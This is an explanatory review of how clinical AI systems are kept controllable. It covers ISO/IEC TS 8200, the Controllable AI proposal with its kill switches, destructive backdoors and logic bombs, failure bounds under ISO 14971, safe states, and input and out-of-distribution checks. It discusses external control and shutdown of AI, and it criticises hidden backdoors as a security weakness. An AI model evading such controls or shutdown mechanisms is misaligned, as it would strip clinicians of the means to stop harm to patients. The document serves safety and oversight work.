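# Controllability of clinical AI: keeping failures within safe bounds, and what explainability adds

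## What controllability means and how it differs from explainability

An AI system is controllable if a controller can intervene in how it works. The controller may be an authorised person, such as a doctor or hospital technician, or another system outside the AI. In medicine, the practical issue is whether anyone can notice that the AI has gone wrong and intervene before a patient is harmed. Explainability is the ability to give people an understandable account of why a system produced an output. Discussions of safe medical AI often treat the two as the same property, but a system can have either without the other.

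Clinical AI takes several forms. Image readers detect signs of disease in X-rays, mammograms or photographs of the retina. Risk scores turn a patient's measurements into a probability, such as the probability of sepsis within the next few hours. Dosing systems calculate how much of a drug to give, and some, such as automated insulin pumps, also deliver it. Language models draft letters, summarise records and answer questions. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed more than 1,600 AI-based medical devices onto the market, according to Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟*, an article on an Arabic-language news site. The article adds that the forms differ in risk because an image reader performs one defined task, and a trial can measure how well it does so, while a language model is more flexible and more prone to produce false, incomplete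 or invented information.

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that such an invention led to a London patient being invited to diabetes screening although he did not have diabetes. His medical record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, which listed diabetes and suspected heart disease and gave a fake hospital address. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time. According to Patient Safety Learning, the summary left out the tonsillitis and recorded chest pain and shortness of breath, which it attributed to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease".

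Explaining this error would mean tracing how the tool got from a sore throat to heart disease. The question for control is who could have stopped the entry from reaching the record, and the answer is already fairly clear. A representative of the National Health Service (NHS) said that a medical summariser, a member of staff, had spotted the mistake, got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. He called this a one-off human error. Perhaps it was, but the design also allowed one slip in saving to undo the summariser's correction. Software that refused to file a draft once a reviewer had marked it as wrong would probably have stopped the error, even if nobody knew why the tool had produced the angina diagnosis.

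Detection often comes later than it did in London. In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* described a patient in England who was wrongly told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but an AI scribe, a tool that turns a consultation into a written note, had dropped the word "null". Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, found that patients are often the ones who notice such errors. By the time a patient reads the letter, every member of staff who could have corrected the draft has failed to do so.

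A hospital that waits to learn why a failure happened before it acts can wait for years. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* describes two lawsuits over TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the nose and sinuses. Both plaintiffs had a carotid artery injury and a stroke, one after an operation in June 2022 and the other after one in May 2023. The cause may be the AI functions, the instrument tracking, the way staff set up and used the system, or something outside the system. The manufacturer's owner says that no evidence links the AI to the injuries. In September 2026, a Texas appeals court was still ruling on which documents the manufacturer had to disclose.

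### Two ways to explain a model

People use "explainable" for two different things. Developers can build a model that is interpretable from the start, such as a score that adds two points for a high heart rate and one for age over 65. A clinician can follow the whole calculation, which is itself the explanation. Developers can also build a model too large for anyone to follow and add an explanation afterwards. Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable AI*, name several methods for doing this. Feature importance analysis ranks the inputs by their influence on the result. Gradient-based methods measure how the output shifts when an input changes slightly, and for images they often produce a coloured map of the areas that mattered. Rule extraction and model distillation replace the large model with a simpler stand-in.

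An explanation added to a model is an approximation, and it may misdescribe what the model computed. But adding it doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model itself is unchanged. An interpretable model may be less accurate, because it has to stay simple enough to follow. How much either approach helps clinicians catch errors is an empirical question (see "What explanations add to control").

### The ISO/IEC definition

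The definition of controllability at the head of this section follows ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification for AI in any industry. Under this specification, a controllable system must be able to represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

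Suppose a hospital uses an AI that reads chest X-rays, clears the ones it classes as normal without a radiologist, and passes on the rest. To meet the first condition, the system might display how many X-rays it has cleared today, which version of the model is running, and whether the incoming images are of the expected type. To meet the second, it must stop clearing X-rays and send them all to the human worklist when a radiologist orders it to. The radiologist needs the display to tell when the system is failing and the stop command to intervene.

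Neither condition requires knowing the system's reasons. The radiologist needs to know the system's state, meaning what it is doing, and she can know that without knowing why it called a given film normal. A system can also be fully explainable but impossible to control. For example, a hospital could adopt a risk score with a published formula that anyone can check by hand, then build it into the booking software without giving staff a way to reject the result. ISO/IEC state that controllability can matter most for systems whose underlying techniques cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour. They also call it a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is right, since a supervisor who cannot change anything can only watch.

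The specification also rules out an AI system controlling itself. It requires control by an external agent and defines a controllable AI system as two systems, one that performs the AI functions and one that provides the control. On this reading, a language model that checks its own draft has only added a step to its operation. A separate program that compares the draft with the original letter and can block the draft would count as a controller.

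### Safe, unsafe and out of control

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including uncertain ones. This strict rule makes sense in medicine. If nobody can tell whether the X-ray reader is working properly, staff should treat it as if it were not. An out-of-control state is worse than an ordinary unsafe state because the system can no longer receive or carry out instructions that would otherwise be feasible. A broken network connection alone can cause this.

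Safety in this sense is separate from whether the system does what its designers specified. ISO/IEC give the example of a bank's AI that wrongly predicts a borrower will default and blocks the loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it has not entered an unsafe state. The clinical equivalent would be a fault that makes the X-ray reader pass every film to the radiologists, which would increase their workload but leave no film unread.

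A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Suppose the specification for the X-ray reader lists twenty findings, from pneumonia to lung nodules, and requires the system to clear any film that shows none of them. Misplaced feeding tubes are not on the list. If a film shows a feeding tube in the lung but no listed finding, the system clears it as specified, and the patient is in danger. Testing against the specification would not reveal a fault, because the omission is in the specification itself. ISO/IEC accept that designers cannot fully determine in advance the possible outputs of deep learning, the technique behind most modern image readers, so states that nobody has identified can always exist. This concession matters because the framework depends on naming a system's states and steering between them. A controller therefore needs some way to move the system to safety from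 a condition that nobody foresaw.

A controller acts on a system through its control points, which ISO/IEC define as the parts of the system's interface where controls can apply. A control point may be a physical switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. On the X-ray reader, the threshold for "normal", the approval step and the off switch would each be a control point. A person with a given purpose needs only some of them, and the specification calls that subset the span of control. A radiologist might be able to reject a reading, while only the hospital's technical staff can change the threshold.

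Transfer of control is the handover of these points from one controller, who releases them, to another, who takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The handover alone does not change what the system does, because the new controller still has to issue an instruction. This gap is easy to overlook in a hospital. When the X-ray reader hands its cases to a radiologist at three in the morning, the transfer may be complete in the software while the radiologist is asleep or has forty other films to read. ISO/IEC therefore take into account the time and other resources a handover uses, and warn that uncertainty can arise on both sides. They also warn that some side effects are irreversible. For example, correcting the London patient's record would not unsend the invitation.

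Controllability has a different meaning in road-vehicle safety. The car-safety standard ISO 26262, as quoted in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Engineers grade it in four classes, from generally controllable to difficult to control or uncontrollable. This definition describes what a person will probably manage to do in an emergency, whereas the TS 8200 definition describes what the machine permits. Shinde and colleagues object that the car definition assumes an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly to highly automated vehicles. But it accounts for whether a person can react in time, which the AI definition leaves out. A medical device with a working stop button that nobody can reach in time would satisfy both ISO/IEC conditions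 without protecting anyone.

### Direct control, supervisory control and no control

RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory affairs, distinguishes three degrees of control by how much time a person has to intervene. Under direct control, the AI performs a task and then waits for the user to act before it continues. An image reader that outlines a suspicious area on a mammogram and leaves the report to the radiologist works this way, as did the summarising tool in London, where a person had to save the entry. Under supervisory control, the AI senses, decides and acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. An automated insulin pump, for example, adjusts the dose through the night, and the patient can suspend it. With no control, the AI also acts on its own, but no human can intervene in time. Many devices are hybrids, with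 direct or supervisory control over some functions and none over others.

The chapter argues that more human control is not always safer, using the example of a machine-learning robot for eye surgery. The surgeon may not be able to follow the situation and make decisions well enough for the speed and precision the work requires, in which case direct human control adds risk. The chapter recommends continuous oversight together with periodic review of results, for single patients and for groups. Direct control is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the chapter's example, a partly automated car may travel 100,000 km before it has an accident, and by then the driver has stopped paying attention.

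In these labels, "no control" means no timely control by a human. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) separates two roles that the three degrees merge, operating the system and intervening in it, and allows a system to fill either. ISO/IEC also accept a machine as controller, so the surgical robot would be controllable under TS 8200 if an independent sensor could halt it within a millisecond, even though the surgeon could do nothing. The time available to intervene also depends on the clinical setting. Khaberni's article describes an autonomous system that screens for diabetic eye disease in primary care with no retina specialist on the premises. It detected 87.2% of the patients with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Eye disease of this kind usually progresses slowly enough for a later check to catch a wrong answer, whereas the surgical robot's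 errors leave no time for such a check.

### The argument for Controllable AI

The documents so far treat control as a useful property among others. Kieseberg and colleagues go further and propose "Controllable AI" as an alternative to trustworthy AI, the approach behind much official guidance. Their target is a pair of lists. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group has seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and accountability, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has seven characteristics, one of which is that a system be explainable and interpretable. The argument against relying on such lists runs roughly as follows:

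1. Real systems cannot meet some of the requirements, explainability above all.
2. Developers will not give up powerful models for weaker ones that people can explain.
3. Much of the danger lies in the data and the trained model, which can change, so a sound program code proves little.
4. Therefore nobody should presume that an AI system is trustworthy.
5. Therefore operators need methods to detect malfunction and regain control, either by correcting the AI or at least by removing it.

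In this scheme, explanation is one of several ways to notice that something is wrong, and is no longer a requirement.

The best-supported premise is that nobody can fully explain a network with billions of parameters, and the argument relies on it most. The claim about developers is a forecast of commercial behaviour, which Kieseberg and colleagues base on competition between firms and nations and on vague regulation. Even if the forecast is correct, it gives a hospital no reason to buy what developers prefer to sell, and a regulator could refuse to approve it. The premise about changing models applies fully to systems that keep learning in use, because the model testers examine today will have changed by tomorrow. It applies much less to a model that the manufacturer freezes before sale, although the patients and scanners around it still change. The conclusion does not need all three premises.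 If a clinical AI can fail in ways that nobody predicted, as the feeding-tube example suggests and ISO/IEC concede, then operators need ways to detect failures and recover from them, whatever developers do.

Calling controllability an alternative to trustworthiness overstates the disagreement. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of work on the EU's AI Act, counts a system as trustworthy partly because it lets humans oversee or control it. ISO/IEC say that controllability can enhance trustworthiness, and human oversight was on the Expert Group's list from the beginning. The new elements are the priority given to control and the starting assumption that the system will fail.

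Kieseberg and colleagues offer ten techniques, with a warning that the list is incomplete and that not every technique suits every setting:

- Explainability: where an account of the decision or a formal model of the system exists, it can reveal a loss of control directly.
- Sanity checks: fixed limits catch results that cannot be right, such as testicular cancer in a biological woman.
- Corrective model: a second model, with different but overlapping training data and perhaps simpler inputs, generates the limits for the sanity checks.
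- "Divine rules": a separate set of rules overrules an unacceptable decision and raises a warning, or steers a learning system away from it.
- Non-goals: developers train the model explicitly on the outcomes that it must avoid.
- Destructive backdoors: a built-in means of access lets someone shut the AI off completely, mainly in military systems.
- Intentional bias: developers skew the model so that it favours certain results or cannot produce others.
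- Fail-safes and logic bombs: code inside the system resets it or shuts it down when a defined event occurs.
- Transparent decisions: records show which decisions the AI made and whether other processes interfered.
- Transparent data management: records show which data the system used at which point.

In a later restatement for the magazine ERCIM News, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger add checks of the training data for bias or tampering, and non-AI alternatives that may be less exact but that people can explain quickly. For a hospital, the non-AI alternative may be the most important item, because removing a failed AI X-ray reader helps only if radiologists are there to read the films.

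### Unexplained human judgement and the ten points

A comparison with people supports giving explanation a lower priority. Drivers often cannot say why they overlooked a car, yet society demands full explainability from autonomous vehicles. Kieseberg and colleagues argue in the magazine version that people typically want to check only whether a human decision process is more or less correct and, if it isn't, to see it corrected or the person at fault face consequences.

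Much of medicine already relies on judgements that clinicians cannot fully explain. An experienced radiologist may see a tumour at a glance and struggle to say how she recognised it, and her department judges her by how often she is right. So an explanation cannot be a necessary condition for responsible use. But a model differs from a radiologist in important ways. A colleague can question the radiologist, and even a partial answer may expose a mistake. Her errors are also largely confined to her own work, whereas a model used in fifty hospitals can repeat the same error in all of them at once. And the risk of losing her licence helps keep her careful, but a model faces no such risk, so the consequences have to fall on the people and organisations around it. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association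 now assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The comparison with radiologists supports control without explanation only where some equivalent of professional discipline exists.

In their other comparison, Kieseberg and colleagues do not want to give up ten percentage points of accuracy in a cancer detection system in exchange for explainability. Most patients would presumably agree. The figure is hypothetical, and its meaning depends on what "accuracy" measures. If 8 in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, there are 800 cancers among 100,000 women. Losing ten points of sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, would mean missing 80 more of them. If accuracy instead means the share of all readings that are correct, losing ten points would mean 10,000 more wrong readings. At most 800 of those could be missed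 cancers, so at least 9,200 would be false alarms.

In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for conventional reading, according to figures in Khaberni. A ten-point loss of sensitivity would more than cancel that 6.7-point gain. But MASAI compared reading with and without AI, not an opaque model with an interpretable one, so it cannot show whether explainability lowers sensitivity at all. Explanations added afterwards do not reduce the model's accuracy. And where a radiologist makes the final decision, what matters is how many cancers the radiologist and the AI find together, so a slightly weaker model might do better if the radiologist can recognise its mistakes. The example shows that some losses of sensitivity would be too large to accept for the sake of explainability, which few people would deny, but it does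 not show how large the loss would actually be.

### Limits of the proposal

*Controllable AI* is an editorial that Kieseberg and colleagues wrote to start a discussion. They report no experiments and give no measured rate of failures caught or harms averted for any of the ten techniques. They call for extensive experimentation and case studies to find out whether the techniques work.

Those who propose emergency backdoors concede that most IT security researchers would consider them a weakness, and that the destructive kind directly violates the security principles of trustworthy AI. An attacker who finds a backdoor for disabling a hospital's dosing system can use it just as the engineer who installed it can. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a controller as authorised, which suggests a less dangerous way to get most of the benefit. A documented stop function that checks who is using it, and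 records the use, is an ordinary control point. It still needs protection, but its safety does not depend on secrecy.

Shutting down a system is not always safe. It is usually safe for an AI that reads X-rays, provided that radiologists can take over the films, but a drug pump that obeys a shutdown command may kill a patient who depends on the drug. Kieseberg and colleagues require methods for "recalibrating or shutting down" a misbehaving system, but neither of their texts specifies what state the system should end up in. ISO/IEC's concept of a safe state fills that gap, though someone still has to determine what that state is for each device.

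Detection may be the hardest part. The magazine version compares AI with the human digestive system, which it says science does not fully understand but whose severe malfunctions anybody can detect. That is true of food poisoning, but early bowel cancer often causes no symptoms, which is why health services screen for it. The London summary was similarly hard to recognise as a failure because it was a plausible but fictitious record of a common illness, and only a comparison with the patient's real history could expose it. Kieseberg and colleagues want an alarm when a system deviates "too much" from its target or typical behaviour, but they do not give the numerical threshold a hospital would need to set one.

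## Deciding which failures are tolerable

A hospital can raise an alarm when its AI fails too much only if someone has set a numerical limit beforehand. This limit is called a failure bound, and it states how often and how badly the system may fail in use. For example, the hospital using the X-ray reader from the previous section, which clears normal films on its own, takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month. It allows the AI to miss at most 1 clinically important finding per 1,000 X-rays cleared. If the AI clears 2,000 films in a month, two misses are within the bound and a third exceeds it.

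The hospital in the example is invented, but products of this kind exist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that Oxipit obtained the first European CE mark for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays showing no abnormalities. UK radiation regulations still require a human to sign off each report, so a British hospital could not lawfully do what the example describes.

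### From intended use to patient harm

Manufacturers usually set such limits by following ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). EU device law requires continuous risk management but prescribes no method, according to *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, and the British and American regulators both accept ISO 14971 as the main guide.

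The team first states the intended use, which covers the patients, body part, users and setting. For the X-ray reader, the patients might be adults with no recent chest surgery, referred by a family doctor. Each restriction removes some ways to fail. The team must also consider predictable misuse, such as a technician sending it children's X-rays on a busy night. *Functional requirements to mitigate the Risk of Harm to Patients* (García-Gómez, Blanes-Selva and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of family doctors using a palliative-care tool designed for hospital inpatients.

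The next step is to list the hazards, which ISO defines as potential sources of harm. Some arise outside the model. In another of García-Gómez's cases, the laboratory reports creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre, but the model is designed for milligrams per decilitre. The model then receives a healthy value of 1 as about 88, so its input is wrong even though its calculation is correct.

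A hazard harms nobody until a person is exposed to it, which ISO calls a hazardous situation. The team therefore traces each error forward to the patient and notes where someone might still catch it. For the X-ray reader, part of the result could look like this:

| Error | How it reaches the patient | Possible harm | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clears a film that shows a small lung tumour | Family doctor stops investigating | Later diagnosis, worse chance of cure | The cough persists and the doctor orders a scan |
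| AI clears a film that shows a collapsed lung | Emergency doctor sends the patient home | Breathing failure within hours | The emergency doctor looks at the film herself |
| AI flags a healthy film | Radiologist gives the flag too much weight and orders a CT scan | Needless radiation and worry | A second radiologist disagrees |
| Software stops without a warning | Films wait in a queue that nobody watches | Late treatment | An alarm on the length of the queue |

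The team then estimates severity and probability. ISO defines risk as the combination of the two, and *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* interprets this as multiplication. Multiplying is convenient, but it can give many needless scans the same risk score as a death. A team can avoid that by setting a separate limit for each grade of harm. For some errors, nobody can estimate a probability. One example is the feeding tube missing from the X-ray reader's specification, because nobody thought to count films that showed one. ISO (2020) covers such risks in a separate clause of the general guidance to the standard. Without a probability, a team has to judge them largely by how severe the harm could be.

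The team can choose the limit only at this stage. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level. A manufacturer could comply with a limit of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, as long as it could defend the choice.

The last two steps use terms from TS 8200, the controllability specification. The team names the safe state for each hazard and assigns a controller that can bring the system into that state. In the example, the duty radiologist may stop the AI from clearing films, and a monitoring program may suspend it at night.

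### What the AI guidance adds

ISO 14971 applies to everything from syringes to software. BSI, the British standards body, and AAMI, an American association for medical instrumentation, wrote *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), which keeps the standard's process and adds hazards to look for. These concern data, bias, security, the system's autonomy and the difficulty of explaining its outputs. One illustration is an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because the wolf photos often had snow in them. An AI that reads X-rays could learn to recognise the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients, and then wrongly clear a sick patient who was well enough to stand at the ordinary one.

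BSI also warn that teams usually find hazards by drawing on experience with similar devices, which may not exist for AI. Even a careful team's hazard list for a new kind of system is therefore probably incomplete. The US Food and Drug Administration recognised an earlier AAMI version as a consensus standard, according to *AI in imaging*.

In June 2026 ISO published international guidance on the same subject, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026). It excludes large language models and other generative AI, so it doesn't cover tools that draft letters or summarise records. The final draft distinguishes the criteria for accepting a model from the criteria for accepting a risk. For example, a minimum sensitivity of 99% is a criterion for the model, while a limit on missed findings in use is a criterion for the risk to patients. According to the draft, developers should set the model's criteria before development,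 because test results could otherwise influence the choice. A team that has already measured 1.8 misses per 1,000, for instance, could easily justify a limit of 2.

### Why average accuracy is not a failure bound

If 300 of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays show an important finding, software that calls every film normal is 97% accurate but misses all 300 patients who needed help. Accuracy can also mislead when models are less extreme. Suppose two models each make 100 errors in 10,000 films, so both are 99% accurate. The first makes 90 false alarms and 10 misses, and the second makes 10 false alarms and 90 misses. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does ten, the first model causes 190 units of harm and the second causes 910.

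Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, measured the effect of ignoring this difference. They simulated classifiers and compared a default threshold, which suits errors of equal weight, with the best threshold when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. Keeping the default raised the expected harm by up to 196%. The size of the increase depends on their artificial error curves and was smaller for better classifiers. Of the 30 medical machine-learning papers they also examined from the year to November 2022, only one accounted for the harm from errors in its evaluation.

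An average miss rate also doesn't show which patients are affected. Over a year the example hospital might clear 24,000 films and miss 24 important findings, exactly at its bound of 1 per 1,000. Suppose 12 of those misses occur among 2,400 films from one ethnic group. That group's miss rate is 5 per 1,000, and everyone else's is about 0.6. Nash and colleagues note that some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups.

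Finally, the same error can do more or less harm depending on what happens next. Haimerl and Reich give the example of an AI that inspects surgical instruments. If it overlooks a defect, the instrument may go straight into an operation, or the hospital may check it again first. The X-ray reader is in the more dangerous of these positions, because no radiologist checks the X-rays it clears.

### Who sets the figure, and how radiologists compare

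ISO 14971 leaves the first judgement of which failures are tolerable to the manufacturer, which earns more if a loose bound lets the AI clear more films. The hospital knows its patients better but also wants the savings. Sometimes researchers make the judgement themselves. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* found that AI could identify half of normal films at a "clinically acceptable threshold", but patients had no obvious part in deciding what was acceptable. Nash and colleagues propose a group that includes the radiologists' and radiographers' colleges, regulators, industry, patients and the clinicians who rely on the images. Such a group could reasonably set a national limit and let hospitals choose a stricter one. It would also have to define "normal", which currently has no standard meaning. For example, an old, stable scar may be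 unremarkable in an elderly patient with lung disease but a reason for tests in a healthy young one.

The hospital also needs to define "clinically important". In *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*, Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues (2022) had two thoracic radiologists grade findings from 1 (not important) to 5 (critical). The hospital could count every missed finding of grade 4 or 5 as clinically important.

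Radiologists' own miss rate helps show whether 1 miss per 1,000 cleared films is a strict bound. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 films with the reports radiologists had already signed, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses. That is 1.4 per 1,000, slightly worse than the bound. This rate is a minimum, because the reviewers examined only the 5,289 films where the software disagreed with the report. It is also a share of all films, while the bound is a share of cleared films only. A fair comparison would need the radiologists' miss rate among films they called normal, in the same hospital and on the same scale of importance.

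Whether a system stays within a failure limit can depend on the denominator. In *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, an AI cleared about a fifth of 14,057 outpatient films, and all the films in which it missed significant findings were among those it cleared. These misses made up 0.06% of all the films, which is within a limit of 1 per 1,000, but about 3 per 1,000 of the cleared films, which is three times the limit.

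Even with the right denominator, an error rate can be misleading when disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes an emergency-department sample in which 99.7% of the AI's negative results for a collapsed lung were correct. Only 4 of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI missed one of them. A hospital with mostly healthy patients could therefore meet its bound with a poor model, so it should also set a minimum sensitivity.

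### What the bound leaves out

False alarms do not count against the bound. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three AI products on screening films for signs of lung cancer. They produced between 0.065 and 0.147 false detections per examination, against 0.002 for the human first readers. Over 10,000 films, that would be 650 to 1,470 false detections instead of 20. In the example hospital, a radiologist reads every flagged film, as she would have done without the AI, so a false alarm need not add any reading, but the danger is that it sways her towards a finding that isn't there.

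Delay is also left out. A tumour that the AI flags correctly counts as a success even if the film waits six weeks for a radiologist. The radiologists' own misses are left out as well, and these might increase once the AI has removed the easy films and left only difficult ones. Nash and colleagues raise this risk and suggest keeping some normal films in the human worklist. A correct clearance can also mislead. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even when the X-ray is normal, and the AI may not know why the doctor ordered the film.

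The hospital could cover some of these gaps with further limits, such as a maximum waiting time for flagged films. Each new limit adds something to measure, so a sensible team would start with the harms rated most severe in its hazard table.

### The safe state depends on the task

For the X-ray reader, the obvious safe state is to withhold the report and send the film to a radiologist. In *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend that an AI faced with a knee scan distorted by metal implants should recognise the image as unfamiliar and call for human review. They also warn that too many such calls lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding.

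But the radiologist may not get to the film in time. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Adding a film to that queue is not safe for a patient with a collapsed lung. The definition of a safe state therefore needs to include a deadline and enough people to meet it, perhaps one hour for emergency films and a few days for routine ones. If the AI normally clears 2,000 films a month, stopping it gives the radiologists about 67 more to read each day. A hospital that has cut its reading staff because of the AI may have unintentionally lost its safe state.

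Stopping a drug pump when it fails is not always safe, as the previous section noted. Noradrenaline, which keeps up the blood pressure of patients in shock, wears off within minutes, so it is usually safer to sound an alarm and continue at the last rate a clinician approved. Stopping is often safer for a morphine pump, because too much morphine stops a patient's breathing, while a pause mostly means pain. The same pump with the same software fault may therefore need opposite safe states for different drugs. The section on limiting what the system may recommend or do covers dosing in more detail, including a hazard study of an AI for sepsis.

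### Equal to clinicians, better, or no worse for any group

Nash and colleagues propose that an autonomous X-ray reader should be non-inferior to the standards the Royal College of Radiologists sets for people who report chest X-rays. Non-inferior means not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, so choosing the margin means deciding how much harm is tolerable. One argument for this standard is that demanding more of a machine than of a doctor can also harm patients. If the AI is as good as the radiologists but isn't allowed to report, the higher standard harms a patient who waits a month as a result.

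The case for a higher standard rests on the kind of errors AI makes. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, tested an AI on films from four Danish hospitals. When the AI was set to match the 87.2% sensitivity of the radiologists' reports, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the reports, according to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray*. Plesner thinks this is probably because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation and the AI does not. He concludes that an AI reporting alone must be more sensitive than a radiologist just to keep care at its present level.

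In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. ISO observes that people judge a risk partly by whether it seems involuntary, man-made or poorly understood, and an unexplained miss by a machine the patient didn't choose fits all three descriptions. These attitudes are a reason to consult patients and let them opt out, but a weaker reason to set a bound so strict that more patients are harmed while waiting.

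A higher standard also reduces coverage, the share of films the AI can clear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports that in the Danish data, the AI cleared 52.7% of normal films when it missed 2% of abnormal ones, but only 24.5% when it missed 0.1%. For a hospital with a long backlog, losing more than half the benefit matters, though most patients would probably accept that loss.

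An AI can meet either standard on average while doing worse for one group of patients. Requiring it to be no worse for any group prevents this, but that can mean no worse than radiologists are for that group now, or no worse than the AI is for everyone else. Suppose radiologists miss 4 findings per 1,000 in one group and 1 per 1,000 in the rest, and the AI misses 2 and 0.5. Both groups do better with the AI, but its miss rate is still four times as high in the first. Rejecting the AI because of that inequality would leave both groups worse off, so present care is the better minimum standard, and the remaining gap is a reason to improve the AI. Even this minimum is hard to prove for small groups, because a hospital may see too few of their films to measure how often rare misses occur (see "Testing whether the controls work").

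## Screening inputs and handing uncertain cases to a clinician

A hospital can let an AI answer only the cases it handles well, which can bring it within its failure bound without improving the model. The system can leave the other cases unanswered (abstention) or pass them to a clinician (deferral). The X-ray reader from the previous sections defers by sending every film it does not clear to a radiologist. Before clearing a film, it should check that the input is complete and of the right kind, that the input resembles the data used to develop the model, and that the model's confidence is high enough. It should run the checks in this order because a confidence score means little for an image the model should never have received.

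### Checking the input itself

An input gate is a guardrail that checks data before the model runs, and many of its checks are simple. An X-ray file's header lists the body part, the view and the patient's age, so a gate for an adult chest X-ray model can reject images of knees or children's chests. If the model uses measurements, the gate can check that none is missing and that each is in a plausible range. A range check would catch the creatinine value in the wrong units from the previous section. It would miss an error that produces a plausible value, such as a nurse entering a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms in a dosing system, because some patients do weigh that much.

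Headers can be wrong too, so an image-quality gate should also estimate from the image whether the film is blurred, too dark or too light, and whether it shows the whole of both lungs. Developers can program fixed measurements for this, such as the sharpness of edges, or train a small second model on films that radiographers have accepted or rejected. The gate works best in the X-ray room, where staff can repeat a blurred film while the patient is still there.

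Bad films come more often from patients who are too breathless to keep still, and these patients are often the sickest. A strict gate will therefore send many of the most urgent films to the radiologists' queue, which is safe only if a radiologist gets to them quickly.

### Comparing the input with the training data

A film can pass the gate and still be unlike anything the developers trained the model on. Out-of-distribution detection methods try to recognise such films. One common approach uses the long list of numbers that the network computes from each image on its way to an answer. Developers store these lists for the training images, measure how far each new film's list is from them, and flag any film farther away than 99% of ordinary films. A knee film with a wrong header would probably be far outside the usual range. This threshold also flags about 1% of ordinary films, or about 100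 of the example hospital's 10,000 a month.

Subtle differences are harder to detect, because the distance measures how unusual an image is, not whether the difference will change the answer. A feeding tube in the lung is a thin line on an otherwise ordinary chest film, so the detector may score the film as typical. But it might flag every film that has a harmless new text label in the corner.

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested how a change of scanner affects an AI that looks for cancer in digitised prostate biopsies. They scanned 449 slides on two makes of scanner, trained the model on images from one make and tested it on images from the other. The error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every setting they tried, even though the tissue was the same.

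The shift did show up in groups of slides. Olsson and colleagues compared the pattern of predictions on the new images with the earlier pattern and could detect the new scanner from 49 slides. When the laboratory had also changed, they needed only 10 or 12. A hospital that screens its images only one at a time may therefore miss a problem that a batch of fifty would reveal. The same is true of gradual drift (see "Monitoring, stopping and restarting a system in use").

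An AI that performed well on past data can still encounter a shift in new data. Google's mammography AI had performed well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a shift in the data and had to recalibrate the AI's threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

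### Why a raw confidence score can mislead

The last check uses the model's own confidence. Most image classifiers end with a step that turns their internal scores into numbers that add up to 1. If the only labels are "normal" and "abnormal", the model must divide that total between them even for a photograph of a cat, and it may well give "normal" 0.97. The number measures only how much better one label fits than the other, so it can be high even when neither fits.

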